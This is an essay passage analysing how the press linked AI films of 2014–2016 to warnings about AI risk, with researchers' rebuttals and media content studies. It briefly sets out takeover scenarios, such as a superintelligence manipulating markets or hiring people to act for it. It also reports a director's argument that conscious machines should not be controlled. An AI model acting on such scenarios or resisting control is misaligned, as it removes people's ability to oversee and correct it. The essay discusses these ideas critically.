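Garland came close to that question once, in the Scientific American interview. He suggested that an AI might run Britain's National Health Service well, allocating drugs and money without political pressure. Whoever built it would have to specify what counts as a good allocation, and a badly chosen measure could hurt patients even if the machine had no malice or awareness. Fletcher, the interviewer, instead asked about the film, which seemed to him to imply that people won't be able to control AIs.

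Garland replied that people shouldn't try to, because sentient machines "would come with rights". He then objected to the open letter from Puerto Rico. He summarized it as saying that the signatories would ensure that AIs do what people want, and he agreed with that only "provided they're not self-aware".

The best evidence that the films widened the debate is their disagreement with the researchers, who wanted machines that reliably serve human purposes. If such a machine could suffer or have wishes of its own, building it to obey might be wrong, a possibility never raised in the articles that only repeated Hawking's warning. Moffett's legal essay in The Conversation, *Chappie suggests it's time to think about the rights of robots*, discussed both the danger of AI and the rights of robots, and read the film's rival engineers as the two extremes of human concern about AI. Garland, Rutherford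 and Shanahan also brought questions about ownership and regulation into entertainment coverage, where the warnings alone had mostly led to jokes about Skynet.

Giving machines rights wouldn't address the warnings, since societies restrain dangerous people who have rights. A conscious machine might deserve decent treatment and also have goals that would be disastrous for everyone else, so someone would still have to decide what to do about those goals, preferably before building it. The films would have widened the debate more if the interviews had covered both the machine's treatment and its goals. Garland's interviewers didn't ask him how anyone would choose a machine's goals, so it's hard to blame him for not discussing it.

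### What they have said since

In 2017 Blomkamp told Den of Geek, in *Looking back at Chappie, with director Neill Blomkamp*, that critics had misunderstood *Chappie*. He said it wasn't about AI at all, unlike *Ex Machina*. He had used AI because it was an easier way to ask what it means to be sentient, and whether a different kind of conscious being matters less than a human, which he thought it obviously doesn't. If that was always his intention, then Fortune had balanced Hawking's and Musk's views on the risks of superintelligence with those of a director whose film was about sentience.

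Garland remained part of discussions of AI. When his television series *Devs* came out in 2020, he was a guest on the Artificial Intelligence Podcast. In the introduction to the episode, Lex Fridman Podcast's *Alex Garland*, Fridman compared meeting him to his own first encounter with Spot, a Boston Dynamics robot. Hill's *Alex Garland’s Directorial Debut Is Still A Timely Reminder* marked the tenth anniversary of *Ex Machina* by praising its treatment of what makes a mind, the question Garland had set out to ask. Hill's theme does not include the warnings that interviewers repeatedly raised with Garland in 2015.

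Garland's opinion of the technology companies has become much harsher. In 2015 he told TIME that he saw no great evidence of malevolence in them, only power without meaningful oversight. In Film Stories' *28 Years Later interview* (2025), he spoke of his "intense dislike of tech companies and their leaders". He said *Devs* came out of his dismay at people who made fortunes in technology, took the money as proof of their genius, and adopted quasi-religious theories in which they had the leading role, such as the idea that we live in a simulation.

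Garland's view of AI itself has barely changed. That spring, BroBible's *We Asked ‘Ex Machina’ Director Alex Garland About ChatGPT’s New Ability* asked him about software that could imitate the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli. He said that "the problem is not actually AI itself" but the motives of the people who run the companies, who had more power than politicians and were accountable to nobody. He thought AI was coming regardless, "like the tide coming in". The comparison fits poorly with his complaint about the people making the decisions, because nobody controls the tide.

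## What researchers objected to in the coverage

AI researchers objected to the coverage for different reasons, though often to the same headlines. Some thought the danger was remote and said that celebrities and films had exaggerated it. Others thought the danger was real but said that journalists kept describing the wrong one, a machine that becomes conscious and hates its makers.

### The sceptics

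Rodney Brooks, the roboticist whose former company iRobot made the Roomba vacuum cleaner, responded in November 2014, less than three weeks after Musk spoke at MIT. In a post reproduced in Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), he complained about a run of articles in the mainstream press and about high-profile people "who are in tech but not AI", and advised readers to relax. He described the fear as an old one from the movies, naming *2001*, *Colossus: The Forbin Project* and *I, Robot*. In all three, he wrote, a computer decides that humans can't be trusted to run things and starts murdering them.

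In 2014, deep learning was behind many of the recent advances in AI. It could teach a program to recognise a cat in a picture, but Brooks argued that it gave the program no idea of what a cat is and no goals of its own. He thought the Roomba might be the robot with the most intention in the world, since it cleans on a schedule, avoids stairs and circles over a patch of floor when its sensors pick up dirt. Yet it doesn't know that people exist, and it treats a person in its path like any other obstacle. Brooks argued that a machine would need an intention and an understanding of human goals to be evil towards humans, and he expected that to take centuries.

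Brooks's Roomba example is less reassuring than he intended, because a vacuum cleaner that can't tell a person from a table leg is harmless only through weakness. Bostrom worried about a very capable machine that would treat people as obstacles without wishing them harm. Brooks's better argument, which applies whether or not the machine is malicious, was that it could hardly outwit people without understanding them deeply. He thought this would be much harder than landing a winged aircraft on a branch, which engineers had managed only after more than a century of flight.

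Brooks's confidence about the timing is harder to defend. He cited a report by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala on 95 predictions, made since 1950, of when human-level AI would arrive. Experts' predictions looked no different from other people's, and forecasters in every period tended to say it was 15 to 25 years away. Brooks concluded that nobody knows when it will arrive, but then he cannot know that it will take centuries. His post is also out of date where it says that deep learning does not help a machine explain how it knows something. Programs built on deep learning now produce such explanations fluently, though people still argue about how much the programs understand.

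Motherboard reported Brooks's post as a fight with Musk and Hawking and called it an "internet suplex", after a wrestling throw, although Brooks hadn't named either man.

Andrew Ng's comparison of killer robots to overpopulation on Mars, which he made in several places, began as a longer argument in an interview for the website Fusion. The interview survives as Splinter's *The case against killer robots* and had appeared by 27 February 2015, when Robohub's *The case against killer robots* (2015) linked to it. The interviewer introduced Ng as a man who builds AI for a living and is tired of hearing about it from Musk and Hawking. Ng said he saw no path for the software he worked on "to turn evil". People might be dying of pollution on a crowded Mars hundreds of years from now, he said, but working on that today would not be productive. He allowed that some AI might turn evil in hundreds or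 thousands of years, but said he didn't know how to work productively on something so distant. He was more worried that machines would displace workers faster than industrialisation had.

The shorter versions lost most of this. Ng, in *Andrew Ng Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat To Humanity*, applied the Mars comparison to "evil superintelligence" and added that people hadn't even landed on the planet yet. Higginbotham (2016), in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, quoted him at a San Francisco conference applying it to "killer robots". In the interview, Ng was talking about when research becomes worthwhile, but the one-liner sounds as if he thought the whole subject was silly. The Future of Life Institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI* makes the same complaint on Ng's behalf, saying that anyone who knows only the Mars quotation may think he doesn't care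 about AI safety, "whereas in fact, he does". Musk's remark about the demon had lost its hedge in much the same way.

Ng's argument depends on there being nothing useful to do yet. The people who had met in Puerto Rico the month before disagreed, and had published a list of work they considered useful.

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and author, objected to the whole conversation in *The Myth Of AI* (2014), a talk published on Edge. The site's editor, John Brockman, said that news reports of what Musk and Hawking had said prompted the talk. Lanier admired both men but thought they had chosen a "silly way of expressing anxiety about where technology is going". He compared the story of a superior created being to *Frankenstein* and to religion. He expected a mass of incompetent AI systems that people trusted too much, "as opposed to Skynet from the Terminator movies". He also thought the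 fantasy distracted people from existing harms.

Lanier asked his audience to imagine someone 3D-printing cheap drones that fly around killing people. He argued that it would matter little whether teenagers, terrorists or an AI controlled them, because the drones do the harm. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's reply, *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014), compared this to saying that humans rule the planet because of their bodies and not their intelligence. Lanier is right about that drone, since banning or blocking it would protect people no matter who was flying it. But a much cleverer operator could find another weapon or persuade people to help.

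### The wrong danger

Several of the scientists and writers who commented on Lanier's talk answered an argument that Bostrom hadn't made. The psychologist Steven Pinker wrote that AI dystopias project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. He asked why a superhumanly intelligent robot would want to depose its masters or massacre bystanders, since being smart is not the same as wanting something.

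MIRI's writer readily agreed, because this is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. The worry was that almost any goal would give AIs a reason to take over, not that they would be despots. He quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that the AI neither loves nor hates you, but "you are made of atoms it can use for something else". Yudkowsky wasn't writing about a film, but the machine he described would be dangerous without a grudge against its maker like Ultron's.

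The reply also denied that the worriers expected superintelligence soon. A recent survey had asked the most-cited living AI scientists by what year they thought there was a 50% chance of human-level AI, and the median answer was 2050. MIRI's writer and Bostrom both thought later years deserved more weight. They wanted work to start early because they expected it to take decades, which directly answers the point Ng made later in his interview.

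Stuart Russell joined the discussion with *Of myths and moonshine* (2014). "Moonshine" is what the physicist Ernest Rutherford called the prospect of energy from atoms in 1933, less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. According to CSER's *Stuart Russell argues for a new approach to AI risk* (2014), Russell conceded that nobody had proved AI would end the world, but said people needed only a convincing argument for a "more-than-infinitesimal possibility". He wrote that critics had refuted many poor arguments but had left the better ones, by Bostrom and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, largely unchallenged. He wanted researchers to change the field's aim from building pure intelligence to building intelligence provably aligned with human values, much as fusion researchers treat containment as part of their subject. He didn't want governments to regulate basic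 research.

Future of Life Institute staff criticised the press more directly. On their page about myths, they quote the headline "Stephen Hawking warns that rise of robots may be disastrous for mankind" and write that many AI researchers roll their eyes at it. They say such articles, usually illustrated with an evil-looking robot carrying a weapon, summarise the scenario that researchers don't worry about, and they find three mistakes in that scenario.

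- Consciousness is irrelevant, because a driverless car that hits you does the same damage whether or not it feels like anything to be the car.
- Evil is irrelevant too, because the danger comes from a competent machine with the wrong goals. Here the page uses the ants and the hydroelectric dam, as Hawking did on Reddit.
- Robots are unnecessary, because a superintelligence with an internet connection could manipulate markets and pay people to do its physical work.

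The page's writer, from one of the main organisations worried about AI, also sympathises with Brooks and other roboticists, who feel that "scaremongering tabloids" have demonised them with pictures of metal monsters. Brooks thought that people worried about AI were spreading fear.

The correction about goals is stronger than the one about robots. The page's example of a goal is a missile pursuing a target, which doesn't depend on any theory of consciousness. The claim that a program could get people to do its bidding is more speculative, and Brooks's point about how well the program would have to understand people applies to it.

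### How the press reported the open letter

Coverage could stray far from the open letter of January 2015, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), although the letter was public and had only four short paragraphs. The signatories wrote that AI research was progressing steadily and that its benefits could be huge, perhaps including an end to disease and poverty. They recommended research to make AI robust and beneficial, and wrote that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". The letter's darkest phrase is "potential pitfalls", and the words "robot", "superintelligence" and "extinction" don't appear.

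People with very different opinions could sign this letter. The signatories included Bostrom and Yudkowsky, but also Yann LeCun, head of AI research at Facebook, and Oren Etzioni, who would soon attack Bostrom in print. Daniel Weld signed too, and a few months later told the Motion Picture Association's writer that a hostile AI was "pretty far fetched". Tom Dietterich, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), also signed, as did Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, who had co-chaired the AAAI's panel on the long-term future of AI.

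Most of the reports that follow date from 12 January, the day after Musk tweeted the link. Statt's CNET story, *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines* (2015), began with "a sociopathic supercomputer that could enslave mankind". Statt placed it decades away, but wrote that experts were preparing for when, "not if", machines became smarter than people, a prediction the signatories had not made.

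Gorey (2015), in *Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking sign deal*, described the letter as an agreement "to keep AI from ending humanity" and illustrated the article with a Terminator. He wrote in Silicon Republic that the institute didn't see films like the *Terminator* series as fantasy and wanted more regulation. The letter is a call for research and doesn't mention regulation. Gorey then quoted a long passage from it accurately, so readers who got that far could have noticed the difference.

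Other reporters were closer to the text:

- BBC News' *Experts pledge to rein in AI research* correctly reported that the signatories wanted AI to benefit mankind. Its headline suggested that they wanted to hold research back, and the story carried a clip of Hawking saying that machines would supersede humans.
- Griffin (2015), in *Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and others call for research*, gave readers of The Independent a fair summary, with the line about AI doing what people want. The picture's caption was "Stephen Hawking and out of control computers from I, Robot".
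- ITPro's *Stephen Hawking signs open letter against AI "pitfalls"* took its key word from the letter, then described the letter as a plea for "society-friendly robots".
- *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus* (2015), on the science news site Phys.org, had a sober headline and a photograph of Roboy, a humanoid robot from the University of Zurich.

Tegmark complained that within a day journalists had described the letter as a warning of a robot uprising, and that many of them seemed unable to write about AI without a picture of a robot with a gun. None of these reporters went quite that far, but two used film images, though the letter had nothing to do with any film. Studio publicity doesn't explain the choice, because *Ex Machina* was still more than a week from its British release and picture editors already had a stock of film robots.

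The angriest response came from a journalist. Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) accused reporters at CNET and the BBC of not interviewing anyone who had worked on the institute's letter and of filling their stories with Musk and Hawking. The writer interviewed two of the people involved. Viktoriya Krakovna, one of the institute's founders, was alarmed that reporters had concentrated almost entirely on superintelligence. Bart Selman of Cornell said that the letter was meant to calm the hysteria and raise nearer-term problems. "That's one angle that you could worry about," he said of AI taking over, "but it's not that big of a worry for us."

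Selman's position lay between the two camps. He thought a few people should study runaway AI, much as theoretical physicists might calculate the effects of a cosmic disaster. He doubted that adding computing power would set it off, because the difficulty of a problem can grow faster than the resources. But he also wanted to make sure that systems with high-level goals didn't achieve them in dramatically unexpected ways. This is the problem of a misspecified goal, which can arise without superintelligence. A reporter could have explained it using a mortgage company's software, one of the article's examples.

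Popular Science's writer overcorrected, however. CNET and the BBC had misdescribed the letter, but they hadn't invented the concern behind it. The research document that accompanied the letter had a section on superintelligence, and the institute existed partly to prevent human extinction, as the BBC had reported. Days later Musk announced his $10 million and said in a video that civilisation might not recover from some of the possible outcomes. The Popular Science writer then added an update admitting to having "underplayed" the institute's interest in superintelligence.

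The institute, meanwhile, made use of the publicity. *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (Galef, 2015), its own notice of the letter, listed the BBC and CNET stories as sample media coverage, alongside Popular Science's attack on them. A few weeks later, the institute wrote in its newsletter that outlets around the world had featured the letter. Krakovna's alarm was presumably sincere, but the institute wanted AI safety to become mainstream and could hardly ignore such attention.

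### Etzioni's poll

In September 2016 Oren Etzioni, chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, complained in MIT Technology Review about news coverage of long-term AI risk and blamed Bostrom's *Superintelligence* for much of it. He also reported his own poll of experts, and the article's headline claimed that experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity.

According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, in March 2016 the AAAI sent an anonymous question on Etzioni's behalf to 193 of its Fellows, researchers honoured for sustained contributions to the field. The question quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" Eighty of them (41%) replied.

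| Answer | Share | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

The poll is useful evidence that very few of these researchers expected superintelligence soon, which is what Brooks and Ng had said. It can't support the headline, because nobody asked the Fellows whether superintelligence would be dangerous. Etzioni reached the headline's conclusion by treating anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon, and therefore not a threat. But a Fellow who expected superintelligence in 2045 would have given the same answer, "more than 25 years", as one who expected it in 2500.

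One of the 54 was Stuart Russell. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Allan Dafoe, then a political scientist at Yale, and Russell pointed out that Etzioni had counted Russell's answer as evidence that Russell wasn't worried. They noted that Etzioni could as easily have announced that 75% of experts thought superintelligence was inevitable, and that by his reasoning people should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change.

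They also defended Bostrom, who had written that his argument did not depend on AI being "on the threshold of a big breakthrough". In his survey of the hundred most-cited AI researchers, more than half of those who answered gave at least a 15% chance that human-level machine intelligence would be bad on balance or an existential catastrophe.

That figure shows that concern was common among leading researchers, but it combines a disappointing outcome with human extinction, and a 15% chance of either leaves an 85% chance of something neutral or better. The two surveys agree on timing, since more than half of Bostrom's respondents also thought it would take more than 25 years to reach a 50% chance of merely human-level machines. Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), where Dafoe was a research associate, also noted this similarity.

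Dafoe and Russell ended by criticizing the press. "Contrary to misrepresentations in the media," they wrote, the risk did not have to come from "spontaneous malevolent consciousness". They argued that it came from deploying a system more intelligent than the people who specified its objectives, possibly with no way to undo it.

Etzioni's response appeared beneath their article on 2 November. He apologised for quoting an anonymous Fellow who had compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and said that Bostrom had accepted a private apology. He stood by his data but agreed that the media had "misrepresented the implications of Bostrom's work", which he called a major concern. He and Russell probably had slightly different misrepresentations in mind, since Etzioni had mostly objected to talk of danger as if it were close, and Russell to the idea of a malevolent machine. Etzioni's position was also milder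 than his headline; he told Inverse, a science and technology site, that malevolent AI was reasonable to think about over 50 or 100 years or more.

### Did the films discredit the warning?

The researchers' complaints suggest an argument that the film coverage did harm, though none of them set it out in full:

1. Articles that pair the warnings with films lead readers to imagine a conscious machine that wants to hurt people.
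2. Readers take this machine to be what the researchers are worried about.
3. Readers decide that such a machine is far-fetched.
4. They therefore dismiss the researchers' warning.

The coverage supports the first step well. News outlets used pictures of Terminators to illustrate stories about a letter on research priorities, and none of the twenty film features explained that a machine's intelligence and its goals are separate.

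The best evidence that people confused the film version of the danger with Bostrom's argument comes from the experts. Brooks argued against "malevolent AI", Ng against AI "turning evil" and Pinker against megalomaniac robots, though Bostrom's book was already in print and warned of none of these. They may have picked up the idea from news reports, older films or one another. But if experts could make this mistake, ordinary readers probably did too.

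Ng and Brooks found the machine far-fetched because they knew how limited the technology was, but it is much less clear that ordinary readers did. Someone without that knowledge might have been frightened instead, like the actor who said he was scared because Musk was. A frightened reader has misunderstood the risk but hasn't dismissed it, and the institute's writers thought editors ran such headlines because they frightened readers.

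The last step of the argument is doubtful even for the experts. Ng, Brooks and Etzioni also thought that superintelligence was very far away, and a perfect explanation of misspecified goals wouldn't have changed that. It might have changed their view of the people who were worried. In February 2014 Russell had told GiveWell that the subject had long belonged to science fiction and to a fringe of the field, and that some researchers still didn't take it seriously as a result. Others took any talk of risk as a technophobic attack on their work. That supports the argument, but he said it before *Transcendence* opened, so the films of 2014–2016 may have reinforced the prejudice but can't have created it.

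One reply to the argument is that a familiar mistake is a good place to start teaching. The institute's page on myths works because readers already know the robot with red eyes, so the page can correct that picture point by point. Gizmodo's list of misconceptions about AI took a similar form, starting from the commentary that Musk's warnings had set off, and Godwin started from Ultron. Rose (2017), reviewing *Life 3.0* for the Wall Street Journal in *When Machines Run Amok*, wrote that Tegmark asks readers to set aside their "Terminator fantasies" and consider more realistic scenarios. Rose thought the risk had more credence than a few years earlier, partly thanks to Tegmark, but wondered whether killer-robot movies added anything to people's understanding.

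This reply only works for people who read the correction. Someone who sees a headline with a Terminator under it may never see the institute's page, and most of the writers who corrected films were scientists and science journalists whose readers already liked science. A correction also takes up space in an article, as it did in the Motion Picture Association's.

The other reply is that the coverage prompted researchers to publish their views, which is partly documented. News reports about Musk and Hawking led to Lanier's talk, which led to Russell's comment and to MIRI's explanation of the argument about goals. In January 2015 Edge asked its contributors what they thought about machines that think. MIRI's *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI* (2015) reports that the question mentioned Bostrom, cited Hawking's international headlines and drew nearly 200 essays. In 2016 Etzioni's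 complaint about the coverage led to an article by Dafoe and Russell in MIT Technology Review.

But all of those readers were already interested in ideas, and Russell appeared in none of the twenty film features. *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a post on the blog Slate Star Codex, listed leading researchers who were worried, in response to another writer's list of those who weren't. The press had quoted worried physicists and entrepreneurs so much more often than worried AI researchers that someone had to compile a list to show that AI experts were worried too.

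The celebrity warnings are also hard to separate from the films. Lanier and the Edge contributors were responding to Musk, Hawking and Bostrom, and mentioned *Terminator* or *Frankenstein* in passing. Those publications would probably have mentioned the three men without any new film. The harm is easier to connect with films because the pictures came from them, though *Terminator* and *I, Robot* were already years old.

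### After 2016

Etzioni later wrote another article for MIT Technology Review, *How to know if AI is about to destroy civilization*. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists the warning signs he proposed, including fully self-driving cars, AI doctors and programs that formulate their own learning problems. He thought a machine passing a full Turing test would come too late to serve as a warning. The summary still calls him a noted sceptic, but he had earlier argued that the danger was too distant to matter and was now suggesting how people might detect it in advance.

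The Future of Life Institute's 2015 letter asked for research, but its 2025 Statement on Superintelligence calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The institute counts 134,015 signatures on the statement and 11,251 on the letter. These totals include members of the public, so they don't measure expert opinion. In March 2026 the institute published a declaration objecting to replacing people with AI and to concentrating power in unaccountable institutions. The BBC's headline about experts pledging to rein in AI research was wrong about the January 2015 letter, but it would fairly describe what the institute now wants for superintelligence.

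## What counts of news articles show

The researchers complained about particular headlines, but bad headlines are easy to find. Content analysis, which means coding and counting features of many texts by fixed rules, can show whether those headlines were typical. *Reading risk in online news articles about artificial intelligence*, a 2015 master's project, remarks that media accounts often discuss the existential risk from machines that surpass human intelligence. Counts from the same years suggest that this discussion was a small part of newspaper coverage of AI, and that the coverage was more often hopeful than fearful. But none of the main studies was about films, and they did not cover most of the publications that paired films with warnings.

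### Thirty years of The New York Times

Fast and Horvitz (2016), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, collected the more than three million articles that The New York Times published between January 1986 and May 2016. They kept the paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", more than 8,000 in all. Three paid online workers rated each paragraph for relevance and for optimism about AI, and marked which hopes or concerns from a prepared list it expressed. Horvitz, of Microsoft, had signed the 2015 open letter.

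Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by about two or three to one over the thirty years. AI's share of all articles began to climb steeply in late 2009, and optimistic and pessimistic articles increased together. The workers agreed only 70% of the time on whether an article was optimistic or pessimistic, but random disagreement would tend to make the gap look smaller than it was. So this newspaper, at least, was not generally alarmist about AI.

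By the end of the period, fear of losing control appeared in more than three times as large a share of AI articles as in the 1980s. The instructions to workers defined it as "Humans lose control of powerful AI systems, e.g., Skynet or 'Ex Machina' scenarios." Within two years of the release of *Ex Machina*, two computer scientists were using the film to explain the idea to strangers. This also makes the count harder to interpret. The corpus included film reviews, and a worker who read a summary of *Ex Machina* would probably have ticked the box, so the category mixes Bostrom's warning with film plots.

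Loss of control is also a small category. Workers found only 231 mentions of it in thirty years, in fewer than 3% of the paragraphs. Fast and Horvitz counted a concern if a single worker ticked it. When they checked that rule on another concern, military uses of AI, about a fifth of the tagged paragraphs were mistakes. At the same error rate, more than forty of the 231 would be mistakes.

The example given of this fear comes from 2009, five years before *Transcendence*. It describes computer scientists debating whether to limit research that might lead to a loss of human control, apparently on the AAAI panel that Horvitz co-chaired. Researchers had therefore brought the worry to the newspaper well before the films or Musk took it up.

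Fast and Horvitz mention Musk and Hawking only in an example. To illustrate growing concern about machines without ethics, they quote a 2015 article on why "people like Mr. Musk and Mr. Hawking" worry. They didn't count how often the newspaper named either man or Bostrom.

The newspaper's own "science fiction" keyword was most closely associated with AI articles in the early 1990s, but the share of AI articles that discussed AI in fiction rose over the whole period. These findings can both be true because the keyword measure depends on how well a label separates AI articles from all the others, which gets harder once AI also appears in stories about cars and start-ups. The keywords for 2010–2015 do include "doomsday", alongside "driverless vehicles" and "e-learning".

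They also trained a program on the workers' labels and ran it on Reddit posts from 2010 to 2015 that mentioned artificial intelligence. Fear of losing control rose there too. This is evidence that the trend went beyond one newspaper, but the two sources aren't independent, because people on Reddit share and discuss news stories.

### Other counts

Chuan, Tsai and Cho (2019), in *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers*, studied five newspapers: The New York Times, The Washington Post, the Los Angeles Times, USA Today and the New York Post. They searched for "artificial intelligence" from January 2009 to mid-September 2018 and drew 399 articles at random, in proportion to each newspaper's and each year's output. Three graduate students coded each article as a whole. Well over half of the search results came from The New York Times, so the findings overlap with those of the previous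 study.

The main topic was business in 143 articles, science and technology in 96, threats in 34, and science fiction in 15. About 53% of the articles mentioned at least one benefit of AI, and 48% mentioned at least one risk. Half of the 34 articles about threats also discussed benefits.

The coders also scored how specifically each article described a risk. Articles were fairly specific about job losses, privacy and misuse, but vaguer about threats to human existence and runaway systems. This fits the hand-coded film features, whose writers repeated the warnings without the reasoning behind them. These results support the criticism that coverage was vague more than the criticism that it was alarmist.

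Chuan and colleagues coded for celebrities as sources but report no figure for that category. A figure might not have helped much, since a coder could reasonably have put Musk under business and Hawking under science.

Garvey and Maskal (2020), in *Sentiment Analysis of the News Media on Artificial Intelligence*, tested a complaint similar to the researchers' own, that public worry about AI came from negative coverage, particularly journalists' use of imagery from *Terminator*. They called this belief the "Terminator Syndrome" and thought it might discourage scientists from talking to reporters. They used a Google program to score the emotional tone of news data from 1956 to 2018 and found no support for the claim that coverage was negative.

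Their method can't settle the matter, however. Fast and Horvitz had used human readers partly because ordinary sentiment analysis doesn't measure optimism or pessimism about the future. A review that calls *Ex Machina* brilliant may score as positive even though it describes a robot leaving a man to die, and a calm paragraph on human extinction may score as neutral. Text analysis also misses photographs of Terminators, which were often what the researchers objected to.

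Ouchchy, Coin and Dubljević (2020), in *AI in the headlines*, looked only at articles about the ethics of AI. Their database search found 479 different items published after the start of 2013, and they kept 254. None of the 254 dates from 2013, and 129 are from 2018. They coded 173 articles as balanced or neutral, 55 as critical and 26 as enthusiastic. The most common issues were prejudice in algorithms (57 articles), privacy (55) and transparency (45). Discussions of matters of life and death were mostly about military uses.

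Ouchchy and colleagues contrast this practical coverage with the sensational dangers of film and television. The contrast is partly a result of their decision to exclude articles that covered fictional content. Even so, seven of the articles they included cited Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics as an ethical principle, while eight cited utilitarianism. The example they quote on prejudice, about soap dispensers that ignore dark skin, comes from a 2018 article that used a film's anniversary as an occasion to discuss biased software. Its title begins "2001: a Space Odyssey turns 50".

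The three researchers did not code for Hawking, Musk or Bostrom. NC State interviewed them for *How We Write About AI Ethics* (2020) and summed up their finding as reporters doing a good job with room for improvement. Their paper is harsher about the articles' content, concluding that the writers seemed to know too little about either AI or ethics.

For their factsheet *An Industry-Led Debate*, Brennen and Nielsen analysed eight months of reporting in six mainstream British outlets and found that it often amplified companies' self-interested claims about what AI could do. According to the Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, the work dates from 2018. Nearly 60% of articles were tied to industry products, initiatives or announcements, and a third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from academia. The factsheet's summary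 mentions neither films nor Hawking, Musk or Bostrom. The study is too late to show anything directly about 2014–2016, but it is a reason not to assume that the press was naturally hostile to AI.

| Study | Corpus | Tone | Films and the three men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast and Horvitz | The New York Times, 1986–2016; over 8,000 paragraphs | Optimistic articles 2–3 times as common as pessimistic | *Ex Machina* in a definition; fiction tracked; men not counted |
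| Chuan and colleagues | Five US newspapers, 2009–2018; 399 articles | 53% mention a benefit, 48% a risk | Science fiction a topic; celebrity a source, without a figure |
| Garvey and Maskal | News data, 1956–2018 | No support for a negative bias | *Terminator* imagery part of the claim they tested |
| Ouchchy and colleagues | 254 articles on AI ethics, 2014–2018 | 68% balanced, 22% critical, 10% enthusiastic | Articles on fiction excluded; men not coded |
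| Brennen and Nielsen | Six UK outlets, eight months | Often uncritical | Not mentioned in the summary |

### Why the studies disagree

The counts differ most between The New York Times, where optimism was far more common than pessimism, and the ethics articles, where criticism was twice as common as enthusiasm. Most of this difference comes from how the articles were chosen. A report on a new translation program rarely mentions ethics, and an article that does mention ethics usually discusses a problem. The studies also used different scales. Fast and Horvitz counted an article as optimistic if its average rating was even slightly above the midpoint, and Ouchchy and colleagues might have called many of those articles "balanced".

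An article's tone can also differ from its frame. *From Skynet to Siri* (2018), a University of Delaware study of three newspapers and a cable news network, found that the two most common frames for AI were social progress and a Pandora's box or Frankenstein's monster, but most of the stories were positive. A reporter can open with Frankenstein and still be enthusiastic about the product, and a program that scores the whole text for tone would miss that frame.

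These studies are evidence against the charge of alarmism if it means that the press was mostly negative about AI. But Krakovna complained that reporters had concentrated on superintelligence, and the Future of Life Institute complained that they kept describing an evil robot. The categories reported by Fast and Horvitz, Chuan and colleagues, and Ouchchy and colleagues don't separate a machine that turns evil from one that pursues the wrong goal, so an article that explained Bostrom accurately could receive the same code as one that got him wrong.

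Counts of elite American newspapers may also miss the coverage at issue, even if they describe those newspapers accurately. Only one of the twenty film features described earlier appeared in any of the five newspapers that Chuan and colleagues studied. That was the Washington Post interview with Garland, which does not name Hawking, Musk or Bostrom. The others ran on entertainment and technology sites, on blogs, in magazines and in other newspapers. Tegmark says The New York Times rejected the *Transcendence* op-ed.

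*Where exactly between utopia and dystopia* (Cools, Van Gorp and Opgenhaffen, 2022) used a program that groups articles by vocabulary to study coverage in The New York Times and The Washington Post from 1985 to 2020. Articles on AI and automation were most prominent under work, art and education. The arts pages, which include film writing, were evidently one of the main places where readers met the subject, although the "art" topic covers much more than films.

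### The timing test

If film releases gave editors a reason to write about AI risk, the number of such articles should jump around each opening and then fall back. Warnings should produce jumps around the dates they were made. Testing this requires a monthly or, better, weekly count of articles that discuss the dangers of AI, with film reviews counted separately, since a review of *Chappie* would appear when the film opened even if editors had no interest in AI risk.

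The release dates help separate the films' effect on coverage from that of the warnings. None of the six films opened between August and December 2014, when Musk and Hawking gave their best-known warnings, so a rise in coverage in those months would be hard to attribute to the films. *Chappie* and *Terminator Genisys* opened in March and July 2015, not close to the main warnings. The other two 2015 films are harder to separate from the warnings, because *Ex Machina* opened in Britain ten days after Musk tweeted the open letter and *Age of Ultron* opened in the United States four days after TED released Bostrom's talk.

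The release dates of *Ex Machina* help with this problem, because the film opened in Britain in January 2015 and in the United States in April. Newspapers in both countries could report the open letter and Musk's gift in January, but the film was showing only in Britain. If the film increased coverage of AI risk, the number of articles on the subject should have risen more in Britain than in the United States in late January, and more in the United States in April.

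*Transcendence* opened before the famous warnings and *Ex Machina* after them. Comparing their coverage would test whether journalists needed quotations from Musk and Hawking to use a film as an occasion to write about AI risk. If they did, *Ex Machina* should have prompted more risk articles per review.

Fast and Horvitz and Chuan and colleagues publish only yearly figures, which allow a much cruder version. The percentages that Chuan and colleagues report imply these numbers of articles in their sample:

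| Year | Articles in the sample |
|---|---|
| 2013 | 8 |
| 2014 | 10 |
| 2015 | 24 |
| 2016 | 67 |
| 2017 | 123 |
| 2018 (to mid-September) | 142 |

Coverage more than doubled in 2015, when four of the six films opened. The films may have contributed, but so may the open letter, Musk's gift and DeepMind's Atari program, which all came that year. Coverage then nearly tripled in 2016, when *Morgan* was the only one of the films to open, and kept growing. Threat as a topic reached its highest level in 2018. This timing, along with the steep rise in New York Times coverage that began in 2009, makes it unlikely that the films drove the overall growth in AI coverage. They could still have caused short bursts of articles about risk, which yearly totals would hide.

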